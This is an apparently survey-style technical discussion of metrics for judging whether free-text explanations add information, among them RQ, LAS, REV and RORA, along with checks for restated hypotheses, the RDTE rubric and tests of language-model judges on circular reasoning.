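Theorem provers and entailment classifiers test whether an explanation supports a hypothesis, but not whether reading it helps anyone. Rationale Quality (RQ) and Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) come closer to measuring this, because they give higher scores to explanations that improve an observer's predictions. The observer can be a person but is usually another language model. Both scores build on the idea that a model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs.

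### Rationale Quality

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, introduced RQ, the gain in accuracy on the correct label y\*:

$$\text{RQ} = \text{Acc}(y^* \mid x, r) - \text{Acc}(y^* \mid x),$$

where x is the input and r is the explanation. They trained one copy of T5-Base, a small language model, on the e-SNLI pairs alone and another on the pairs with their human explanations. The first labelled 90.95% of the test pairs correctly and the second 98.72%, so the human explanations earned an RQ of 7.77 percentage points.

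The highest possible RQ in this test is 9.05 points, the difference between 90.95% and 100%. If every explanation only stated the label, as in "The answer is entailment", an evaluator trained on such sentences could copy the label and reach the maximum, so these explanations would score higher than the human ones.

The form of a restated hypothesis reveals the label without naming it, because restatements take a different form under each of the three labels. To measure this label leakage, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained another T5 that was given only the explanation, without the premise or hypothesis. It labelled 97.67% of the pairs correctly. Adding the premise and hypothesis improved accuracy by only about one point.

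An explanation can leak the label and still add information. For example, "A violin is an instrument" has the form "X is a Y", which fits entailment pairs far better than neutral ones, so a model could guess the label without seeing the premise or hypothesis.

RQ also can't distinguish between explanations of easy pairs. For the 91% of pairs that the evaluator already labels correctly, no explanation can score above 0. If the violin pair is one of them, "A violin is an instrument" and a copy of the hypothesis both score 0. An explanation can score above 0 only on the other 9%, where any text that reveals the label is enough.

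The score can also be negative. When T5 generated both the label and the explanation, its e-SNLI explanations scored −0.86. An explanation that supports a wrong label can mislead the evaluator, so a low RQ may reflect a wrong answer rather than a poor explanation. For commonsense questions, *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that model-written explanations lowered an evaluator's accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%.

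### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for leakage with a metric called LAS. A T5 simulator predicts the label ŷ given by the model being explained from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it can predict ŷ from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0).

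The average gain in each group is

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\right),$$

where n_k is the number of explanations in the group, êᵢ is an explanation, and each indicator is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The final score gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

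In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 100 raise it from 80% to 85%. The plain gain is 18.5 points, but LAS is 12.5 because the leaking group counts for half of the score instead of nine tenths. LAS therefore reduces the reward for leakage but doesn't remove it, since stating the answer still adds the full 20 points within that group.

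The correction is least reliable when almost every explanation leaks, as in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, compared with 85% in CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions. At the e-SNLI rate, a test set of about 9,800 pairs would have roughly 300 non-leaking explanations. These would determine half of the score, so each would count about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero and LAS is undefined.

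To validate the metric, three of the researchers took the place of the simulator, T5, for 600 examples. Their results correlated with T5's at .53 for leakage and .29 for the gain from an explanation. They could guess the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

Crowd workers seemed to prefer explanations that leaked the label. On a five-point scale, they rated SNLI explanations from which T5 could guess the label 3.21 on average, and the others 3.02. Their ratings did not correlate well with LAS.

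Hase and colleagues also tried to train a model not to state its answer. For each explanation, the reward was

$$\alpha\,p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - (1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y \mid \hat e),$$

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The model gains when its explanation helps the simulator alongside the input, and loses when the explanation gives the label away by itself. A related form of this training reduced leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% for one model on the commonsense questions. Across four comparisons, however, only one change in LAS was statistically significant.

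### REV and the vacuous rationale

With REV, Chen and colleagues replaced the no-explanation baseline with a vacuous rationale, a sentence that only joins the input and the label. The score should then measure what an explanation adds beyond that sentence.

The derivation starts with a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives the label y a probability of p, then −log p is 0 when p = 1 and grows as p falls. Let b be the vacuous rationale, let g′ be an evaluator that sees only b, and let g be an evaluator that sees b and the explanation r. The uncertainty before and after adding the explanation is

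$$-\log g'[b](y) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log g[r,b](y).$$

REV is the reduction, which is the first quantity minus the second:

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r,b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

An explanation that only repeats b should score about 0. One that adds relevant information should score above 0, and one that points to a different label should score below 0. The average over a test set estimates *conditional V-information*, the information about the label that a given family of models, V, can extract from the explanation beyond what it extracts from b. The score therefore depends on which model family is used.

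For NLI, Chen and colleagues start with a template in which the premise "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to" the hypothesis, depending on the label. A paraphrasing model then rewords the result so that the evaluators can't just learn the templates. The sentence about the dog in the surf came from this process. For question answering, a model turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". Chen and colleagues trained both evaluators, which are copies of T5 Large, on correct labels and human explanations.

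The human explanations in ECQA, a set of detailed explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions, had an average REV of 0.79. The e-SNLI explanations averaged only 0.075, and explanations that T5 wrote for the correct e-SNLI labels averaged 0.008. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to templates such as "A implies B", which most of the e-SNLI explanations follow. On ECQA, the vacuous rationales scored low on REV but high on RQ and LAS.

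For 230 ECQA questions, crowd workers rated explanations from the dataset's human writers and from three versions of T5. REV ranked these four sources in the same order as the workers did, while RQ and LAS reversed the last two. This is modest evidence, since a random ranking of four sources would match the workers' order one time in 24. The study also left out the vacuous rationales, so it didn't test whether REV matches human ratings of those.

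On 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV was above 0 for about the same explanations that people judged to support the answer, with 80% agreement.

Some individual scores are less reassuring. For a question about where people keep old pictures, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34, although it only joins the question to the answer. A human explanation that described a space shuttle as a vehicle designed for space travel scored 0.32. Another near-restatement, which only linked a day of housework to getting tired, scored 1.36, well above the average for human explanations.

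REV also does not test whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues tried the irrelevant sentence "Driveways are located in cars" as an explanation for a question about where to put a car near a house. It scored 0.43, almost as much as the human explanation's 0.48.

### When the baseline already gives the label away

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that the vacuous rationale often reveals the label by itself. An explanation then has almost nothing left to add. Suppose that g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 after reading only the baseline, and that g raises this to 0.99 after reading the explanation as well. With natural logarithms,

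$$\text{REV} = \log 0.99 - \log 0.98 \approx 0.01.$$

Even an explanation that made the evaluator certain would score only 0.02. If the probability under the baseline had been 0.50, an explanation that raised it to 0.99 would have scored 0.68.

This is a serious problem for NLI, where a baseline that links two sentences with "indicates" practically names the label. The ECQA baselines also contain the answer, but the evaluator isn't given the question or the five options, so it still has to work out which words in "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" are the answer. This probably explains part of the large gap between the ECQA and e-SNLI scores.

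Human e-SNLI explanations gained 0.075 on average, so the baselines must have left at least that much uncertainty. T5's explanations for the same correct labels gained only about a tenth as much, so a lack of remaining uncertainty can't fully explain their low score. Chen and colleagues' diagnosis that these explanations give little reasoning still seems plausible.

Jiang and colleagues also point out that human readers judge an explanation with the question in front of them, while REV's evaluators have only the vacuous rationale. In their experiment, an "explanation" that repeated the question scored 0.436, higher than any REV score in their main results. It probably scored this high because the question helps the evaluator find the answer in the vacuous rationale, whereas a person who already has the question would gain nothing from rereading it.

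### How RORA treats leaking words

RORA drops the vacuous baseline and compares the explanation with the input alone:

$$\text{RORA} = \log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x).$$

Here Θ is an ordinary evaluator that sees only the input, and Φ is an evaluator trained to ignore words that leak the label. Without that training, stating the answer would raise this score just as it raises RQ. Jiang and colleagues train Φ in three steps:

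1. **Find the leaking words.** A very simple text classifier learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. A method called integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributes to its predictions, averaged over the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaks. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model because it is more likely to rely on giveaway words than on reasoning.
2. **Rewrite them for other labels.** A version of T5 fills in the marked words once for each possible label. In "The answer is True", for example, it might replace "True" with "False". The training data keeps the original correct label, so the altered word is no longer a reliable clue to it.
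3. **Train the evaluator to ignore them.** Φ learns to predict the correct label from all the rewritten versions, using *invariant risk minimisation*, a method that favours clues that work equally well in every version.

For the last step, let Lᵉ be the prediction error on version e. Training minimises

$$\sum_e \left(L^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\left\|\nabla_{w}\,L^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2_{w=1}\right).$$

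The second term measures how much Φ could improve on one version by scaling its outputs up or down, and λ sets the term's weight. The term is small when the same predictor is close to the best one for every version. A fact that stays the same across versions can help keep it small, unlike a word that is right in one version and wrong in another.

Jiang and colleagues rewrite the words that leak the label rather than leave them blank, because a blank can leak it too. In "He did ___ ride a horse", the missing word is almost certainly "not". Rewriting also limits the damage when the first step marks a word that doesn't leak the label, since T5 usually puts the same word back.

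RORA could still miss a copied hypothesis in NLI. The classifier in the first step takes only the explanation as input and identifies words that signal a label across the whole dataset. "A woman is playing an instrument" contains no such word. It reveals the label because it matches the hypothesis, which is an input to Φ but not to the first classifier. Explanations that use "implies" or "not" should be easier to detect. Jiang and colleagues tested RORA only on question answering, so these are predictions.

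### The StrategyQA test

Jiang and colleagues ran their main test on StrategyQA, a dataset of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation lists the facts that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compared such explanations with vacuous rationales, with the sentence "The answer is True" (or "False"), and with the human-written facts followed by that sentence.

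| Metric | Human facts | Vacuous rationale | States the answer | Human facts plus the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | .138 | .376 | .406 | .406 |
| LAS | .024 | .131 | undefined | undefined |
| REV | −.038 | −.005 | .147 | .145 |
| RORA | .115 | .043 | .038 | .119 |

The metrics use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. RQ, LAS and REV rank the human facts below the vacuous rationales. Only RORA ranks the facts higher, and its score barely changes when the answer follows the facts.

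The three steps clearly matter, because when Jiang and colleagues removed them, explanations that stated the answer scored .673 and human facts scored .121. The highest possible average would be about .69 if the evaluator could only guess between "True" and "False" without an explanation.

REV did much better on ECQA, where human explanations scored .284, vacuous rationales .013 and sentences that stated the answer −.010. The corresponding RORA scores were 1.30, .325 and .025. REV's improvement on ECQA supports the objection about baselines, since each ECQA question has its own set of possible answers, while StrategyQA always has the same two. NLI is closer to StrategyQA because it has three fixed labels.

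These results are for question answering, not NLI, and Jiang and colleagues built the test themselves. RORA was designed to remove giveaways like "The answer is True", and a restatement in ordinary prose may be harder to detect. Vacuous rationales also scored much better when the threshold for leaking words was higher, and all the scores fell towards 0 when λ was above 100. The ranking was stable over a fairly wide range of settings in between.

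### Human ratings of support and new information

Jiang and colleagues also collected human ratings for explanations that four language models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. They asked three crowd workers whether each explanation justified the answer. Workers who said yes were then asked how much information it added "beyond just reiterating what is stated in Question and Answer", from none (0) to sufficient (3). An explanation that did not justify the answer received −1. Chen and colleagues had asked nearly the same two questions.

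Asking people to rate support and new information separately is a better way to assess restatements than asking a single question about quality. A worker can accept that "The answer is True" supports the answer and still give it 0 for new information. Workers were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, so the ratings do not measure truth.

Averaging the ratings loses some of this detail. Suppose one worker rates an explanation −1 because it fails to support the answer, another rates it 0 because it adds no information, and a third rates it 1 because it adds a little. The average is 0, the same as for a restatement that all three workers recognise as empty. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by taking a majority vote on support before they averaged the information ratings.

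| Author of the explanations | Human rating | RORA | REV | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | .283 | −.066 | .316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | .253 | −.083 | .311 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | .100 | −.035 | .121 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | .061 | −.013 | .071 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people did, but so does RQ, which fails badly on explanations that state the answer. Agreeing with people about which models write better explanations is therefore weak evidence that a metric detects restatements. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the human ratings was .36, compared with .05 for REV. That is a clear improvement, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

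### New content and usefulness

In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are more useful when they supply "implicit content", information relevant to a pair of sentences but not stated in either. One model explained the relation between the sentences, and another used the explanation as a hint to predict that relation. The researchers combined three models in both roles, using 800 examples from each of four datasets.

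To reduce leakage, they replaced label words such as "yes" and "contradiction" with "XXX". They then compared the accuracy of the predictions with three measures of how the explanation relates to the sentences:

- *Causal strength* compares the words of a possible cause with those of a possible effect, using a model trained on examples of causes and effects. The explanation joins whichever side gives the higher score.
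- *Entailment probability* is a classifier's estimate that the first sentence and the explanation together entail the second.
- *Cosine similarity* compares numerical representations of the explanation and the pair.

Zaninello and colleagues expected only causal strength to reflect both relevance and novelty. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy, pooled over the models that made the predictions.

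| Dataset | Causal strength | Entailment probability | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | .68 | .53 | .28 |
| StrategyQA | .62 | .48 | .21 |
| e-CARE (causes and effects) | .54 | .53 | .36 |
| e-RTE-3-it (entailment in Italian) | .90 | .17 | .18 |

Causal strength has the highest correlation on every dataset, though only by .01 on e-CARE. The correlations are between condition averages, not individual explanations, and each dataset had just eight conditions: no explanation, human explanations, and two kinds of explanation from each of three models. One kind supported the correct label, and the other described when that label might not hold. The conditions differ in much more than the amount of new content.

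The measures also probably do not isolate new content, and Zaninello and colleagues acknowledge that the measures do not separate novelty from relevance. An explanation that copied the second sentence would have an entailment probability close to 1. It would probably also score well on causal strength, since every word in the effect would also appear on the cause side. Replacing label words with "XXX" would leave the copy unchanged.

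The accuracy figures may also reflect leakage. On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 50% without an explanation, 61% with human explanations and 95% with supporting explanations from a DeepSeek model. A model that has been told the label can reveal it without using any of the masked words, though the DeepSeek explanations may have been much clearer than the human ones.

### Training costs and the choice of evaluator

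All the metrics from RQ to RORA need labelled examples and trained evaluators, and usually thousands of explanations. RQ and REV each use two evaluators. REV also depends on good human explanations for training, which e-SNLI may not provide. RORA uses four models: the simple classifier, the model that rewrites words, and the two evaluators. To score a language model's explanations, Jiang and colleagues had the model explain the training questions as well as the test questions. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) avoids this training by having GPT-4o list what an explanation adds to the hypothesis.

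The way an evaluator is trained can reverse the result. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained T5 on e-SNLI pairs without explanations, and it labelled 90.7% of the test pairs correctly. Adding human explanations at test time lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, to 67.6%. A T5 trained with explanations reached 98.1% when given the same explanations, 7.4 points above the first model's accuracy without them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the first model had trouble with negation, which is common in explanations of neutral pairs.

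Recent studies often use large language models as simulators without training them for the task, but these models can answer many questions without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that explanations only slightly changed such simulators' predictions on text classification. When they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", an "explanation" that just named the predicted class beat every other method of the same type. They recommend including a baseline like this in every such test. For NLI, researchers could score copied hypotheses alongside the real explanations and check whether the copies score higher.

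Another option is to change what the observer has to predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a predictor a model's answer to one question and ask how the model will answer a similar one. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

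If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.3. Repeating the original answer should not raise the score, because the predictor already has it. In NLI, "A violin is an instrument" could help someone predict how a model will label a new pair about a man selling a violin, while "A woman is playing an instrument" would not.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The gains may not extend to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that models' ordinary explanations helped none of its five simulators. After being trained to explain themselves, the models gave explanations that helped weak simulators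 but misled strong ones.

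## Checks that look for restatement directly

Evaluators can also look for restatements without training a simulator, either by comparing the explanation with the hypothesis or by changing the input to the entailment test. Most of these checks need only a few lines of code and an existing model, but each accepts some empty explanations or rejects some good ones.

### Comparing the explanation with the hypothesis

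The simplest check counts shared words. One version ignores small words such as "a" and "is", then divides the number of distinct words that E and h share by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(E,h)=\frac{|W(E)\cap W(h)|}{|W(E)\cup W(h)|},$$

where W(E) is the set of words in the explanation and W(h) the set in the hypothesis. A copy scores 1. "A violin is an instrument" scores .25 against "A woman is playing an instrument", because the two sentences have four distinct words between them and share only "instrument".

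A developer who flagged every sentence scoring above .5 would catch the one about the bandaged head wound, which scores .80, but miss "The lady is playing a musical instrument", which scores .40. The developer would also flag "The woman is playing a violin, which is an instrument", which gives the right reason but scores .75 because it repeats the whole situation.

Sentence similarity is meant to catch paraphrases. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the check measures the angle between the two vectors u and v:

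$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A copy scores 1, and a paraphrase should score close to 1. But these networks tend to overrate shared words, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" might count as the same statement. The check can also miss a restatement in a long explanation, because one vector represents all of it. Comparing h with each sentence separately reduces that problem.

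Entailment in both directions is a stricter test of sameness. If E entails h and h entails E, the two are true in exactly the same situations. This test catches the example of the lady with the musical instrument, provided the classifier or prover treats the words as equivalent. It still misses a restatement if E adds something irrelevant, such as "and grass is green".

A check for mutual entailment also flags some good explanations. Suppose the hypothesis is "The shape is a square" and the explanation is "The shape is flat and has four equal straight sides and four right angles". The two statements entail each other, but the explanation would help someone who had forgotten what a square is.

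### Withholding the premise and deleting sentences

Another check removes the premise and flags the explanation E if E alone entails the hypothesis h. This catches copies and paraphrases of h but accepts "A violin is an instrument".

The check wrongly rejects explanations that give a reason but also repeat the premise. For example, "The woman is playing a violin, which is an instrument" entails the hypothesis by itself because it contains both the premise and the reason. Many people write explanations this way, so a high failure rate on this check does not show that restatement is common.

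Withholding the premise doesn't work as a check for many question-answering tasks, because they have no premise. For the hypothesis "A suit of armor conducts electricity", the explanation "A suit of armor is made of metal, and metals conduct electricity" has to supply the whole argument. Any complete explanation should entail the hypothesis on its own, as this one does, so the check would reject every complete explanation and accept only incomplete ones.

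An evaluator can instead delete the parts of the explanation that assert the hypothesis, and test what remains. For each sentence s in E, the check asks whether s alone entails h. It then keeps

$$E'=\{s\in E : s\not\models h\}$$

and tests whether P and E′ together entail h. This works for the armor question, because neither of the two facts entails the hypothesis by itself.

The result depends on how the evaluator divides the text. "The woman is playing a violin, which is an instrument" is a single sentence that entails the hypothesis, so the check would delete the reason along with the restatement. Splitting it into "The woman is playing a violin" and "A violin is an instrument" would avoid this. But splitting can also cause the check to miss a restatement, as in "Someone is playing an instrument. That person is a woman", where neither sentence entails the hypothesis alone.

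If a trained classifier does the rescoring, the evaluator has to count an empty E′ as a failure, because the classifier would probably accept the violin premise alone. A formal prover would reject that premise alone but would still accept the premise about the laughing children.

### Scoring a copied hypothesis

The copied-hypothesis control tests the metric instead of looking for restatements one by one. For every item, the evaluator submits the hypothesis as its own explanation and compares the two scores:

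$$\Delta = s(P,E)-s(P,h)$$

Here s(P, E) scores the real explanation and s(P, h) scores the copy. If good explanations do not score clearly higher than the copies, the metric cannot detect restatements. Any accurate entailment score fails this control.

The control requires one extra score per item and no human ratings. Jiang and colleagues used the same idea when they scored both human-written facts and sentences that only stated the answer. A control should include paraphrases as well as exact copies, since a metric may handle the two differently, as Entailer's proof score does.

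Passing the control is weaker evidence than failing it. A metric could reject copied hypotheses because it penalises short texts, and still give high scores to long restatements.

### A worked example with four explanations

The following table is a worked example that applies the checks to the three violin explanations and to a fourth that combines two of them: "A violin is an instrument. A woman is playing an instrument." Each check treats the explanation as a whole, except where the check deletes sentences. The example assumes that a formal prover makes every entailment decision correctly.

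| Check | Fact about violins | Restatement | Conditional restatement | Fact and restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome | accept | flag | flag | accept |
| Word overlap above .5 | accept (.25) | flag (1.00) | accept (.40) | flag (.75) |
| Sentence similarity above .9 | accept (expected) | flag | accept (expected) | accept (expected) |
| Entailment in both directions | accept | flag | accept | accept |
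| E entails h without P | accept | flag | accept | flag |
| Delete sentences that entail h, then rescore | accept | flag | accept | accept, without the restatement |
| Entailment score no higher than the copy's | flag | flag | flag | flag |

No single check gives the desired outcome in all four columns. Deletion comes closest, because it removes the restatement from the combined explanation and keeps the fact. Entailment in both directions also accepts the combined explanation, but leaves the restatement in it.

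The conditional restatement passes every check except the copied-hypothesis control, which flags everything, so combining the other five would not catch it. "Playing the violin implies playing an instrument" shares few words with the hypothesis, does not entail it on its own, and is necessary for the formal proof. Testing the explanation on a new pair, such as one about a man selling a violin, would expose it, but someone would have to write those pairs.

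The desired outcome in the last column is also debatable. A reader who wants a reason gets one from the combined explanation and can ignore the second sentence. That sentence is a bigger problem for a program that must prove each sentence separately, because it is the same statement the program was originally meant to prove.

### The RDTE rule against restating the conclusion

Programs that build entailment trees need a way to reject bad decompositions. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) wrote a scoring guide for this that includes an explicit rule about restatement. They used the guide to label a dataset called RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment).

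The guide takes its criteria from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. In 1977 the philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed that a good argument has premises that are relevant, acceptable and sufficient. A premise is *relevant* if its truth affects whether the conclusion is true. It is *acceptable* if it is true or the people in the discussion would grant it. The premises are *sufficient* if together they give enough grounds for believing the conclusion, though how much is enough depends on the setting.

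Weir and colleagues turned these criteria into scores from 1 to 5. Annotators rate each premise for relevance and, on science questions, for factuality. They also rate redundancy, where 1 means that a premise only repeats other premises and 5 means that its information is new. They then rate the sufficiency of the whole decomposition, using more than 30 questions that limit the score. For example, a decomposition with a false premise can get at most 3.

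One of these questions asks whether any premise essentially restates the conclusion "without adding/removing any information". If one does, the decomposition scores at most 2. Weir and colleagues treat only scores of 4 and 5 as valid, so a restated conclusion makes the whole decomposition fail.

A sample judgment in the paper applies the rule to a decomposition like the fourth violin explanation. The hypothesis is that a suit of armor conducts electricity, and the premises are that metal conducts electricity and that a suit of armor conducts electricity. The decomposition scores 2. Without the restatement, it would still not support the hypothesis, because the remaining premise does not connect armor with metal. In the violin case, the remaining fact would be sufficient, but the RDTE rule would still cap the explanation's score at 2.

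The guide allows an exception. A premise may paraphrase the hypothesis if another premise connects the wording of the two. A decomposition printed in one of the paper's prompts fits this description:

- Hypothesis: the role of decomposers in a food chain is to break down dead organic matter.
- First premise: the role of decomposers in the food chain is to break down dead organisms.
- Second premise: an organism is a source of organic matter.

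The first premise nearly repeats the hypothesis, but the second explains why breaking down dead organisms counts as breaking down organic matter. The exception would also protect the explanation of the square if a second premise gave the definition. But a model could easily abuse the exception by rewording any hypothesis and adding a premise that the two wordings mean the same thing, which would give someone who doubted the hypothesis no reason to believe it.

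The rule also checks one premise at a time. In another sample judgment, the hypothesis is that the Moon and Earth are two objects, and the premises are "the Earth is an object" and "the Moon is an object". This scores 5. Splitting a claim into parts is a legitimate proof step, since the program can then look for evidence of each part separately. But the split doesn't explain why the Moon counts as an object.

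### How well models apply the guide

Four of the RDTE researchers labelled about 1,000 decompositions written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, with two people scoring each. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 79% of the labels, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier datasets with much vaguer instructions. Krippendorff's alpha was .53, which is far from perfect, but the crowd workers who judged whether e-SNLI explanations gave new information had agreed no better than chance. The tasks differ, and the RDTE annotators had written the guide themselves, so the detailed questions may account for only part of the improvement.

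Only 27% of the decompositions scored 4 or 5. The sample deliberately included wrong answers, so this figure is not the rate at which the models explained correct answers. On science questions, no decomposition of a wrong answer scored high enough to count as valid.

Weir and colleagues also report that 36% of the decompositions had at least one redundant premise. They told annotators to use a separate tick, not a lower redundancy score, for a premise that restates the whole conclusion, so the 36% mostly reflects premises that repeat one another. They don't report the total number of ticks.

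The researchers then tested how well models could tell valid decompositions from invalid ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted decompositions that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid ones that the model accepts. They combined the two in a score that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{0.25\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

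They preferred precision because a search program that accepts a bad step wastes time on everything below it. The table gives percentages. The first three columns are for science questions, and the last is for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf NLI model | 42 | 68 | 45 | 44 |
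| Entailer's model | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4, prompted with examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4's judgments | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

More than half of the science decompositions that the off-the-shelf model accepted were invalid by the RDTE standard. The small model did better after training on about 18,000 judgments by GPT-4, but it also rejected 43% of the valid decompositions.

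These scores cover every kind of fault, so they do not measure how often any model caught a restatement. The small model may have learned the rule only indirectly. The printed instructions that GPT-4 followed omit the cap of 2 and mention restating the hypothesis only in the definition of redundancy, where the human annotators had instructions to leave it out.

The worked examples in the longer prompt are inconsistent too. For the hypothesis "Natural selection cannot occur without competition for unlimited resources", a restating premise gets a redundancy score of 1 in one judgment. In the next judgment, "natural selection requires competition for unlimited resources" gets 5, although it means the same thing. Both decompositions get 2 for sufficiency, but the second does so because its other premise is false.

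### Paraphrase detection in TREEWISE

Weir and colleagues built the trained models into TREEWISE, a program that looks for proofs of an answer in a collection of documents. For each hypothesis, it works as follows:

1. It retrieves documents and checks whether any of them entails the hypothesis directly.
2. It compares the hypothesis with those it has already examined. If their sentence vectors have a cosine similarity of .9 or more, it treats the two as paraphrases and links the new one to the earlier one's proofs.
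3. A language model draws inferences from the documents and proposes about 40 decompositions.
4. The entailment models reject the decompositions that look invalid.
5. The program repeats the process for each premise that remains, until it finds a proof or runs out of its search budget.

The comparison in step 2 is meant to save time, because an earlier version of the program often searched for a proof of the same statement in several wordings. It should also offer some protection against circular proofs. If a premise restates the hypothesis and the similarity is high enough, the program does not search for a separate proof of the premise, and counts it as proved only if it can prove the hypothesis.

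A paraphrase that scores .85 would get past this check. The program would then waste its budget on the same question in different words, but it would not produce a false proof, because the final premises must still follow from the documents. Entailer has no such requirement and can rely on the model's own rating of the paraphrase as true.

The researchers compared TREEWISE with and without the models trained on GPT-4's judgments. They measured accuracy and "tree integrity", the lowest score GPT-4 gave to any step in a proof tree.

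| Questions and source of facts | Accuracy | Tree integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Science, WorldTree | 72.8% → 79.2% | 71.6 → 75.2 |
| Science, Wikipedia | 69.0% → 73.2% | 71.9 → 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% → 51.3% | 62.9 → 66.6 |

The gains in accuracy are the stronger result, since the correct answers do not depend on GPT-4's judgments. The gains in integrity are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 also supplied the judgments that the new models were trained to imitate. Both versions of the program used paraphrase detection, so the comparison does not measure its effect. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the rule against restating the conclusion from that of the rest of the guide.

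### Whether language-model judges notice circular explanations

Weir and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer judges on related faults, but none appears to measure how often a judge accepts a bare restatement of the hypothesis.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing circularity itself in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions of mathematics problems, and asked 25 models to find the faulty steps. In 758 of the solutions, the reasoning looped back to an earlier step. For these solutions, people scored 81.7 on a measure that combines performance on good and bad steps. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 63.8, and GPT-4o scored 62.4. Models trained specifically to grade reasoning steps averaged 52.9, compared with 50 for random guessing on the whole benchmark.

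Looping back differs slightly from restating the hypothesis, because a solution can repeat its third step in its seventh and still contain a complete argument, while a one-sentence restatement has no earlier step to repeat. But the results suggest that judges of that generation tended to approve steps that added nothing. Across all types of error, Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted 89% of the good steps and caught only about half of the bad ones.

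A later test, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), used longer and harder arguments. It collected more than 1,300 proofs that models had written for 272 university-level problems. Mathematicians and computer scientists spent over 1,000 hours grading them with a guide designed to penalise hidden fallacies and circular reasoning. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable of them, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

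Some of the faults were circular, as in one graph theory problem where models assumed the result they were supposed to verify. Gonzalez and colleagues observe that the human graders penalised broken logical dependencies, while the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. They do not count circular proofs separately, so the 38% is not a failure rate for circularity. A subtle gap in a graduate-level proof is much harder to spot than a sentence that repeats the hypothesis, so GPT-5.2 Pro might catch nearly every restatement of the violin hypothesis. Newer models might also do better on the proofs.

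Empty text influences recent judges less than real arguments do. Cai and colleagues looked at answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation. The judges accepted 36% to 39% of these answers after reading a plausible explanation, and 10% after reading a generic text that didn't support the answer. Some of that 10% may be ordinary variation between runs. The generic text also contained no claim that the answer was correct, so the result does not show how judges would react to a text that asserts the answer without a reason.

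Chan and colleagues likewise tested their judge, Gemma 4 31B, on explanations that looked relevant but did not entail the hypothesis when combined with the premise. It rejected almost all of them. The test does not cover restatements, because a restatement does entail the hypothesis.

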